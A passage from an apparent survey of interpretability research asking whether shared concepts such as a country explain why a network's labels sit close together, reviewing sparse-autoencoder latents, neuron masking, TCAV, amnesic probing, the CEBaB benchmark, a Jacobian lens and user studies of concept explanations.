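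The cuisine latents are thematic because they connect a country with its food. The one for "Mexican cuisine and cultural elements" might also connect food with dress. We could test this by giving the model a sentence about Mexican clothing that mentions neither food nor Mexico and checking whether the latent activates.

Another latent responds to olives and olive oil, and is especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. A shared product like this could help explain why two countries are close, but we are asking whether a shared country explains why two products are close.

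Some of the descriptions are clearly unreliable guides to what a latent contributes. One of the top early latents for Thailand is described as "African countries and geography", and one for Australia is described as being about India. A description based on a latent's strongest examples may not cover the weaker activations that matter in this comparison.

The study also includes a test that doesn't depend on descriptions. The researchers rewrote the statements to remove references to the country, then trained linear probes to predict the country from the model's internal vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, the average F1 score reached 53.2%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing, and was above 30% in every layer. The country can therefore be predicted from the model's vectors for statements about its food and customs that don't name it, which is good evidence for the first claim in the thematic sense.

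A linear probe for Mexico could work by adding up one direction for tacos and another for street musicians, even if the two directions are unrelated, so its success isn't yet evidence of a shared component. Training the probe on statements about food and testing it on statements about dress would help rule out this explanation.

Khanuja and colleagues also changed the model's internal vectors while it was writing. They subtracted the average profile of the other countries from one country's profile, used the SAE to turn the difference into a direction in the model's own space, and added a multiple of that direction to the vectors.

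When asked to describe a sunset, Gemma normally wrote about clouds and damp earth. When steered with the vector for Thailand, it wrote about smoke from offerings, decorated boats and processions. Two language models compared steered texts with those Gemma wrote when the prompt named the user's country. They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The steered text won 16 of 25 comparisons and lost 5 for Mexico, but won only 5 and lost 11 for Egypt.

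The combined vector evidently affects the output, which partly supports the third claim. But the vector consists of many latents, some for food, some for places and some for institutions. Adding them all should make the model mention Thai food and Thai temples in the same text even if nothing inside it connects the two. The researchers didn't switch single latents on or off, so we don't know whether one latent would have activated the others.

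### From food to family life

If food and family customs share a Mexican component, removing the neurons a model uses for questions about Mexican food should also make it worse at questions about Mexican families. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on six models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 cultures. They used questions about food, work and sport to find the neurons, and questions about education, family, and holidays and leisure to test them.

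They chose the neurons for a country in four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the rate is 0.03, switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about 0.06.
2. Subtract the score that the neuron gets when the question is missing and only the answer choices remain. This removes neurons that merely help with the format.
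3. Keep the 0.3% of neurons with the highest scores, but drop those that matter most in simple reading exercises where the answer is a country named in the passage.
4. Drop neurons whose score for this country is less than half a standard deviation above their average for all 16 cultures.

Yamamoto and colleagues then masked the remaining neurons and ranked the cultures by how much accuracy each one lost. When they masked the neurons for Mexico, Mexico ranked 1.17 on average across the six models. Since ranks are whole numbers, it must have lost the most in five models and come second in the sixth. Spain was the next most affected, with an average rank of 3.83, compared with the 8.5 expected from random ranks.

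This is the best evidence in this group for a link across topics. Neurons that the researchers found using questions about food, work and sport also mattered for education, family and holidays, mostly for the same country. The link is thematic, and it supports the third claim because the researchers removed the neurons and measured the answers.

The topics may not be fully separate, though, since questions about holidays can involve food. Spain's position also suggests that some of the neurons represent something broader than Mexico, such as the Spanish language or a shared history. The pattern was less clear on a test of etiquette.

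A more serious limitation for our purposes is that every question names the country. The masked neurons may help the model get from the word "Mexico" to facts about Mexico. To connect a sombrero with Mexico, the model has to go in the opposite direction, from the object to the country, and it may use other neurons for that. The reading exercises in step 3 remove neurons that only pass on the name, but can't remove those that use the name to look something up.

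Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at single neurons. A general signal for "Iran" should help with most Iranian questions, but the top neuron for Iran had a positive score on only 38% of those that the model answered with confidence. It also had high scores for Azerbaijan. The researchers conclude that such neurons mainly store pieces of knowledge about a culture. If so, the model connects a country's food and its family life through a group of neurons with overlapping functions rather than a single neuron for that country.

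Much of the knowledge isn't specific to any country either. Yamamoto and colleagues found a separate group of neurons that contribute to answering questions about all cultures. Masking them in Gemma 3 12B reduced accuracy on the test questions from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Masking the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 63.6%. So if masking such neurons moves two Mexican things apart, the cause may not be specific to Mexico.

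### Capitals, currencies and languages

Another experiment comes closer to isolating a single country component. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (June 2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and it answered every question correctly. For each prompt, they took the five most active SAE latents at every token and layer. They connected two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text, which left small connected groups that they call components.

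The researchers tested what a component does by setting its latents to zero. When asked for the capital of China, the unchanged model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, the most probable answers were "Madrid" at 39%, "Warsaw" at 10% and "Rome" at 9.5%, all capitals of other countries. When the researchers instead removed the "capital city" component, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, and the top five answers included names such as "China" and "Shanghai".

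The main China components were identical for the questions about the capital and the currency, so the researchers could try swapping one country for another. They switched off the China component, amplified the one for Nigeria, and asked for the language of China. The model's top answer was "English", Nigeria's official language, with a probability of 71%. "Yoruba" came second, followed by the first letters of "Hausa". Swapping the country produced the expected answer in 96% of cases on average. Swapping the relation, such as getting a language when asking for a capital, worked in 93%, and swapping both at once worked in 90%.

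The results contain both taxonomic and thematic relations. The component for "capital city" is taxonomic, because without a country it still leads to members of one kind. The component for a country is thematic, because it affects a city, a currency and a language. Both support the third claim, because changing them changes the answers predictably.

However, the prompts name the country here too, and most of the country components begin in the first layer. Such a component may largely represent the word "China" in the question. Swapping it for the Nigeria component would then be much like replacing "China" with "Nigeria" in the prompt, and we would expect Nigerian answers even if the vectors for "Abuja" and "English" had nothing in common. The experiment shows that one component can lead to several facts. To explain why two labels are close, we would also need to know whether the facts themselves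 activate the component.

The latents' Neuronpedia descriptions were again a poor guide. None of the components from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentions Spain, so a search for "Spain" would have missed them all. Some components for the word "beautiful" had the opposite problem, as they included latents described as being about Scotland.

### Countries as neighbours

The experiments on neurons and components measured only the models' answers. In *The Culture Within* (October 2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues also measured how close countries are to one another in the model's internal vectors. They wrote 9,261 short scenarios about customs in 75 countries, for example whether a host in Indonesia should open a birthday present straight away. For each country, they averaged the vectors at the end of the prompts and subtracted the average over all countries. They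 then computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of countries.

The average distance between countries in the same part of the world was 72% to 81% of that between countries in different regions. The three models in the study, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, arranged the countries similarly, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.86. For 43 of the countries, Arif and colleagues could compare the distances with answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey about topics such as family, religion and trust. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.52, and between 0.23 and 0.44 after they removed the influence of geography.

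These results are taxonomic, like the clusters of German towns in BERT, because they compare countries only with other countries. They also give the second claim some indirect support, because they relate distances to something the countries share. But each country has its own scenarios, so two countries could also be close because their scenarios describe similar situations, such as receiving gifts. In another analysis, Arif and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the vector moves when the prompt names the country. The distances between countries would be more convincing if they were also calculated from that movement.

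In all three models in that analysis, naming the United States moved the internal vector less than naming any other country did. Similarly, Khanuja and colleagues had found that when prompts to Gemma 2 9B named no country, 33.1% of the texts were closest to the profile of the United States and 26.9% to that of the United Kingdom. Prompts that name no country are therefore not culturally neutral. If we estimated a vector for Mexico by subtracting their vectors from those of prompts that name Mexico, the result might partly represent being unlike the United States, which is true of many other countries too.

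The study also shows that the distances between countries may reveal little about a model's answers. Arif and colleagues added a false statement about the custom to each prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that matched the real custom fell from 58.2% to 17.6%, yet the new distances between countries had a correlation of 0.96 with the original distances.

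Arif and colleagues then used SAEs to look for latents that predict whether a model will answer correctly despite the false statement. In Qwen 3.5 27B, a single latent predicted this with an AUC of at least 0.83, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for a probe on the whole vector. This latent becomes active when the model is about to depart from what the prompt states, even if the statement is true. It doesn't represent a country and is neither taxonomic nor thematic, so its accuracy supports only the first claim, and for a different concept.

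Controlling the answers with this latent was much harder than predicting them. In a sample of 200 prompts, Qwen gave the right answer 46.2% of the time. Switching the latent off left this figure unchanged, and switching it on raised it only to 49.5%, compared with 46.0% for a random latent. Tripling the activation didn't raise it further. The interventions did change the wording of at least 83% of the answers. A different intervention, removing the false statement from Qwen's internal vectors before the layers that read it, raised the share of right answers in the same kind of test from 47.0% to 76.5%.

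A latent for "Mexican cuisine" might behave the same way. It could reliably indicate that a text is about Mexico, yet switching it off could leave both the model's answers and the distances between Mexican things almost unchanged. Deng and colleagues had far more success when they changed whole groups of latents across many layers, so a small effect from switching off one latent doesn't mean that countries have no influence.

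### Has anyone tested two labels?

None of these studies directly tests whether two labels are close together because of a country they share. The experiments that remove a country then measure the model's answers, while the study that measures distances compares only countries and doesn't remove what they share. So there is no direct evidence for or against the thematic version of the second claim, the one about sombreros and Chihuahuas.

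The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. We could take sentences about sombreros and Chihuahuas that never mention Mexico, mask the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues' method selects for Mexico, and compare the cosines between the sentences' embeddings before and after masking. We would have to compare embeddings rather than label representations, because the label representations are fixed weights that masking doesn't change. We would select the neurons using only questions about work and sport, so that their topics don't overlap with those of the sentences.

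Masking the neurons for Spain would be a strict control. If it lowered the cosine as much as masking the neurons for Mexico, the two classes would share something like "Spanish-speaking" rather than "Mexican". If neither mask changed the cosine, the closeness would probably have another cause. The model could still store the country in a form that has little effect on cosines, as in the puzzle classifier, which keeps the country on the same axis as food.

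## Does the model use the concepts that describe it?

Masking neurons or swapping groups of latents can change a language model's answers about a country. Most concept explanations come from probes, lists of similar words, or names given to latents, and have not been tested with interventions like these.

### A concept that is present but idle

Suppose a classifier has three labels and represents photographs with three coordinates:

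| | Mexico | Hat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a sombrero | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Photograph of a Chihuahua | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Label "sombrero" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label "Chihuahua" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label "teapot" | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The photograph of the sombrero scores 3 for "sombrero", 0 for "Chihuahua" and −3 for "teapot", so "sombrero" gets a probability of 95%. A probe can use the first coordinate to separate the two Mexican things from the teapot without error. The same coordinate makes the sombrero and Chihuahua embeddings similar, since their cosine is 16/25 = 0.64 with that coordinate and 0 without it.

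But all three labels have a weight of 0 on the first coordinate, so setting that coordinate to zero in every photograph leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Mexico explains why these embeddings are close, but the network doesn't use it to classify the photographs. The same would be true if the three weights were equal but not zero. If they were all 7, for example, Mexico would add the same amount to every label's score, which wouldn't change the probabilities.

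Trained networks can contain unused information like this because a layer may pass on what an earlier layer used, or what was in the input and never removed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task doesn't require them.

### Nudging the vector towards a concept

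Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced one of the best-known tests of whether a class depends on a concept. It is called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, and it works at any layer of an image classifier:

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. Record the layer's vector for each picture.
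2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector v is the direction at right angles to that surface, scaled to length 1.
3. For each picture x of a class such as "zebra", compute how fast the class's score h changes when the layer's vector f(x) moves a tiny step along v.
4. Report the share of the class's pictures for which the score rises.

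The quantity in step 3 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate. In the last layer, the gradient is the label vector. If "sombrero" is (1, 3), "fedora" is (−1, 3) and v = (1, 0) stands for Mexico, then S is 1 for every photograph of a sombrero and −1 for every photograph of a fedora. The TCAV scores are therefore 100% and 0%. In earlier layers, the gradient varies from photograph to photograph, so the scores can fall between 0% and 100%.

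Any set of pictures produces a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 50%. This test removed a misleading result for "dotted", which had high scores for zebras in one layer.

The test rules out noise but not confounding. If the pictures of Mexico were sunnier than the random pictures, for example, that would affect all 500 vectors in the same way. Kim and colleagues describe a relative version that trains the classifier on two concepts, such as Mexican and French street scenes, instead of one concept and random pictures. A statistically significant effect can also be tiny. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average of 52% over 500 runs is more than four standard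 errors from 50%.

In two widely used classifiers, the concepts that mattered for each class were mostly the expected ones, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. A test using only 30 pictures of arms from a search engine found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agreement with expectations makes the explanations plausible, but they may still not reflect how the model actually classifies images.

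Kim and colleagues provide better evidence. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions should do badly on this test, so its accuracy shows roughly how much it had learned to use the image. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern.

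This is decent evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different cues a network relies on. The result may not hold for Mexico and "festive", which overlap far more than a picture and its caption do.

The derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change. Sharkey and colleagues note that such first-order approximations are sometimes poor. Suppose the score for "sombrero" rises with the amount of Mexican scenery up to a limit, and most of the photographs are past that limit. Adding a little more scenery then has no effect, so S is 0, although removing all of it would lower the score considerably.

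TCAV scores, like the cosines between labels, can change while the probabilities stay the same. In the three-label network, adding (1, 0, 0) to every label vector raises S for Mexico from 0 to 1 for every label, so the TCAV score becomes 100% for the sombrero, the Chihuahua and the teapot. As before, using the log-odds between two labels avoids the problem.

### Erasing a concept and measuring the damage

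Elazar and colleagues make a larger change with a method they call amnesic probing. They erase a property from a model's vectors and measure how much worse the model gets at its task. They applied the method to BERT's ability to predict words.

To erase a property, they train a linear classifier to predict it and project out the directions that the classifier uses. They then train another classifier on what remains and repeat the process until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common value. As a control, they erase the same number of random directions. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word that it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any erasure. These are four of the six properties they tested, with all figures in percent:

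| Property | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common value | Word prediction after erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 percentage points better than guessing, yet erasing that property didn't lower the model's performance. The probe for types of names was only 7 points better than guessing, but erasing that property lowered performance by 11 points. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the drop in performance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but the phrase-start result alone shows that finding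 a property in the last layer's vectors doesn't guarantee that the property affects the output.

Erasure may also remove other properties that correlate with the intended one. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output step, which raised accuracy to 97.3%. Retraining with the extra input improves even the intact model by three or four points, so this is roughly a full recovery. The damage therefore came mostly from losing the part of speech.

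The check failed for grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Erasing them removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%. Erasing 738 random directions also reduced accuracy, to 12.3%, so the importance of the relations themselves is hard to judge.

Erasing a concept can reduce accuracy much more for some outputs than for others, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. In one experiment, when BERT predicted hidden words from their context, erasing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, erasing the concept of Mexico could leave it unable to recognise sombreros while reducing overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so we would need to measure the drop in accuracy for each class.

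Hiding the word also changed the results for phrase boundaries. Erasing the starts of phrases now lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing their ends lowered it to 56.2%. Parts of speech mattered most in layer 11 when BERT could see the word, but around layer 3 and in the last layer when it couldn't. So a finding that BERT doesn't use a property for one task may not hold for a slightly different task.

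A lack of damage doesn't prove that a property is unused either. In the version of their experiment where BERT could see the word, Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. After an erasure in any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The network evidently recovered much of the information, perhaps from the surrounding words or from a non-linear trace that the erasure had missed. Sharkey and colleagues point out that interventions may produce vectors that never occur in normal use, so damage can also be misleading.

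### Changing one thing in a text

We can avoid unnatural vectors by changing the input instead. For the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable and asked people to rewrite each one as if one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. The benchmark has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

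A simplified example from the paper is a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. People gave it four stars out of five. When the lobster became terrible, the rating fell to two. If x is the original text, x′ is the edited one and N(x) is the list of probabilities that a model gives to each rating, the effect of the edit is

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

An explanation method must predict this effect, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects. Suppose the edit lowers the probability of four stars by 0.6 and raises the probability of two stars by 0.5, while the method predicts a drop of 0.5 and a rise of 0.4. The distance is then √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

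The baseline in this comparison finds a different review whose aspects match those of the edited text, and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. It uses no information about the model's internals. Most of the methods, including TCAV and one based on the same erasure procedure as amnesic probing, could not beat it.

This is the most direct comparison of an explanation with a concept's actual effect, and widely used methods do poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, though. As adapted for the benchmark, TCAV's prediction depends on the concept and the text but not on the concept's new value, so it is the same whether praise for the food becomes a complaint or the food is no longer mentioned. TCAV may still correctly identify which concepts matter even if it can't predict the size of each change.

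The baseline also benefits from the setting, because four aspects probably determine most of a restaurant's rating. Two reviews with the same aspects are therefore nearly interchangeable. Matching photographs of Mexican hats on a short list of concepts would work less well, because two photographs can differ in many ways that matter to an image classifier.

For the same reason, photographs are harder to edit. We could replace a Mexican street behind a sombrero with a French one, but we can't remove the hat's association with Mexico without turning it into another hat. The edit would therefore test only the influence of Mexican surroundings, which is part of the influence of Mexico.

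### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well the descriptions of its latents fit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such scores would drop if the network had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

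- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, from before training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread, with or without its input embeddings
- a control in which every occurrence of a word gets a new random input vector

A language model then described 100 latents per SAE, in much the same way as for Neuronpedia. To score each description, the same language model received another prompt containing texts with some tokens marked. It predicted from the description alone whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the AUC of these predictions.

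In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Only the control scored near chance. SAEs also often reconstructed the two networks' vectors about equally well. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent represents anything the network has learned.

A likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent for "Mexico", and "the word 'Mexico'" would accurately describe when it activates. The control removes this consistency by giving "Mexico" a different vector every time.

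Heap and colleagues support this explanation with a measure of how widely each latent's activation is spread across different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy H of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Latents in the random models thus mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while some in the trained models were more abstract.

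Despite this result, Heap and colleagues say that some SAE latents in trained networks clearly come from learned computation, and that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. The scores differed more in the smallest models. In earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. This may be because single words already carry meaning, whereas a useful pattern on a chessboard involves several pieces.

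A latent that responds to "Mexico" or "Mexican" is therefore weak evidence for a claim about countries, because an untrained network could have one. A latent that responds to various Mexican things in texts that never mention Mexico would be much better evidence, but we would still have to test whether it affects anything.

### What activates a latent and what it does

Researchers can test a latent's effect by amplifying it and seeing whether the model's text changes as the latent's description suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such attempts. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, sparse autoencoder latents were unreliable for steering models, and simpler methods often did better.

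Arad and colleagues replied in the same year that the choice of latents matters. They distinguish latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output. A latent that mainly detects input patterns can be described accurately and still do little when amplified. Choosing latents by their effect makes steering more reliable, but it requires more than a description of what activates them.

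Causal tests need random baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues left parts of an SAE at their random starting values, and it edited a model's behaviour about as well as a fully trained one. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network instead. If a dictionary of random directions can also edit an answer, a successful edit doesn't show that a trained SAE's directions are special.

Hoang and colleagues studied a case where the concept is unusually well specified, using RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one attribute of a city inside a model without changing the others. Gemma 2 2B places Paris in France and Tokyo in Japan. The test copies the activations of certain latents from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. If these latents represent only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but give the same answers as before about its language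 and continent.

The version of RAVEL in SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, searches for the smallest set of latents that can make this change. Hoang and colleagues applied it to three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, at one layer in the middle of Gemma, and found sets of 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents. The sets are this large partly because each has to work for many cities, and between 40% and 59% of the chosen latents had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled prompts. The search may also have kept some latents it didn't need. Even so, the results look more like many small, local contributions than one latent for each country.

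To find out what each latent does, Hoang and colleagues removed it in up to 64 different prompts. They recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

Δ = scores without the latent − scores with it

If the latent always does the same thing, the changes should point in the same direction in every prompt. One test averaged the cosines between the changes from different pairs of prompts. Another checked whether the changes stayed within a few shared directions.

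| SAE design | Latents with enough data | Changes follow a simple pattern in a few dimensions | Changes follow one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 5 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 424 (36.3%) | 14 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 530 (30.3%) | 6 |

ReLU is the basic design, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input, and Matryoshka is a later variant of TopK. For most of the remaining latents, the changes were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns. Of more than 10,000 latents selected for their connection to countries, only 25 had the same kind of effect every time.

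A latent can have different effects in different prompts, even when it represents the same thing in each, because the rest of the network may use it differently. For example, a latent for France might raise the score of "France" when the answer should be a country and the score of "French" when it should be a language. We can therefore know what a latent represents, and even that it matters, without being able to predict what removing it will do.

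Copying tasks separate the two questions more clearly. In one task, the model sees a sequence of random words. When part of the sequence reappears, the model must supply the word that followed it the first time. A latent that helps with this has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, because they support an operation rather than a fixed piece of information, and call latents associated with facts, such as countries, value-like.

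In four tasks, they counted a latent as pointer-like if it was active in at least 90% of the examples, across nearly all prompts. In a task where the model had to learn which labels go with which words, switching off nine of these latents in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet only three of the 239 pointer-like latents across all tasks and SAEs changed the output in one consistent direction. The model clearly uses these latents, but no single word describes their effect.

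The comparison between designs partly supports the view that better SAEs will solve the problem. The two newer designs had more than twice the ReLU SAE's share of latents with a simple pattern, and on the labelling task the ReLU SAE still reached 76.5% after 25 latents were removed. But the selected latents differed across the three SAEs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to design. The experiments also cover only one layer of a small model and use prompts that isolate each task, whereas ordinary text can require copying and factual recall at once.

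Deng and colleagues' swaps between countries in the same model suggest that groups of latents may be much more predictable than single ones. But those swaps had clear right answers, and we have no such answer when "Mexico" is the proposed link between a hat and a dog.

### Starting from words the model could produce

TCAV starts with examples of a concept and tests whether the concept's direction affects an output. Another approach is to start with the output and look for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) does this with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, named after the table of derivatives it relies on.

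A small change to a model's internal vector h at one layer affects its final vector at the same position in the text and at every later one. Gurnee and colleagues compute the derivatives of these effects and average them over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

If the rows of the matrix W are the tokens' label representations, each row of WJ is the direction at the earlier layer that, on average, does most to raise the score of one token, now or later in the text. Multiplying WJ by an internal vector gives a ranking of the words that the vector makes more likely. (The full method also rescales the final vector before the ranking.)

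The average over prompts is meant to find words that a vector makes more likely in general, not just in one sentence. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The directions come from the model's behaviour, but the readout still only describes a vector, so Gurnee and colleagues also edit the vector. To swap two concepts, they measure how far the vector extends along each concept's direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, if the directions for "Mexico" and "France" are at right angles and the values are 3 and 0, the edited vector has 0 for Mexico and 3 for France.

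They can also suppress all the word directions at once. To do this, they describe each vector as a sum of a few word directions with positive weights, much as SpLiCE does with CLIP's word embeddings. They call the set of vectors that such sums can express the J-space. They don't project out every word direction because there are more of them than the vector has dimensions, so doing that could leave nothing.

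With this part suppressed, the models could still write fluently, parse their input and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning. General damage would probably have made their writing less fluent too, so the selective loss is good evidence that the models use these representations for some tasks. The abilities that survived also show that much of what a model does depends on vectors that the lens would not translate into words.

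Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the difference between thoughts people can describe and processing that happens without their awareness. The technical paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experiences, and the experiments on concepts don't depend on the answer.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement. This connects named concepts to behaviour much more closely than a readout does, but the researchers had just trained these concepts into the model.

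In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which may exclude "Chihuahua" and many dishes. Its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it averages derivatives over many prompts, it can also miss a concept that has opposite effects in different contexts. *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests the readouts aren't unique to Anthropic's models, but it doesn't show that suppressing them has the same effects in other models.

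We could ask a language model for the capital of the country that sombreros come from. If "Mexico" appears in the lens before the answer, and swapping it with "France" changes the answer from "Mexico City" to "Paris", the model has used Mexico as an intermediate step. But the model might not use Mexico when it only has to continue a sentence about a hat. To test this, we would repeat the swap on ordinary sentences about sombreros and Chihuahuas, and measure how it changes the predicted words and the cosine between the embeddings.

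## When do concept explanations help people, and when do they mislead?

One way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps people predict what the network will do. Suppose a classifier labels huskies in snow as wolves because most wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. People who learn this from an explanation should be better at predicting the mistake in new photographs than people without the explanation.

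### Can people predict the network better?

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with three groups. Everyone saw five pictures with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions for seven new ones. One group also received explanations during training, another received none, and the third received maps that highlight whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of how the classifier works. The third group controlled for the possibility that any extra material might make people pay more attention. People in this group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than those who received no explanation.

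Those explanations highlighted parts of pictures and didn't name concepts. *CRAFT* presents a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations. It reports a significant improvement in two of three scenarios on a benchmark that measures how useful explanations are to people. This is good evidence that concept explanations can help, but the third scenario shows that the benefit depends on the task.

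Experiments like these also need many participants to detect a moderate effect. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a longer version with training phases of 5, 10 and 15 pictures. In its wolf scenario, the 161 people who passed the screening were divided among five conditions of 25 to 40 people each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two groups of this size must differ by roughly ten points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The screening also excluded people who failed a practice session, so the results apply to fairly attentive users.

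Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that concept explanations had hardly any advantage over showing examples. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw explanations that add up weights for 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which of the concepts were present in each of ten pictures, and the class with the highest total counted as their prediction. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class. There were always four classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

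| Explanation | Share of a picture's concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the correct list of concepts leads to the network's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. The errors came from people misjudging what was in the pictures. People would score lower with real explanations, which sometimes point to the wrong class even when every concept is recognised correctly.

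However, the study is too small to rule out a useful advantage. The standard deviations were 23.9 points for 8 concepts and 30.2 for examples. If these describe differences between people and the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favour of examples to 18 points in favour of concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from the falling recognition rate and people's preferences. When choosing among explanations, 82% of people picked ones with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% picked 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody made predictions with 64. Even so, a vocabulary of thousands of concepts is clearly useful only if a method selects a few for each explanation.

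Other studies test whether people recognise the concepts. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They also described each candidate they recognised in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions were. The graduate students who chose between classes using only concept names faced a harder test, because their choices could disagree with the classifier's. If all 58 people wrote "Mexico" under the same pictures, we would learn that the pictures suggest Mexico to people, but the network may have grouped them by something else.

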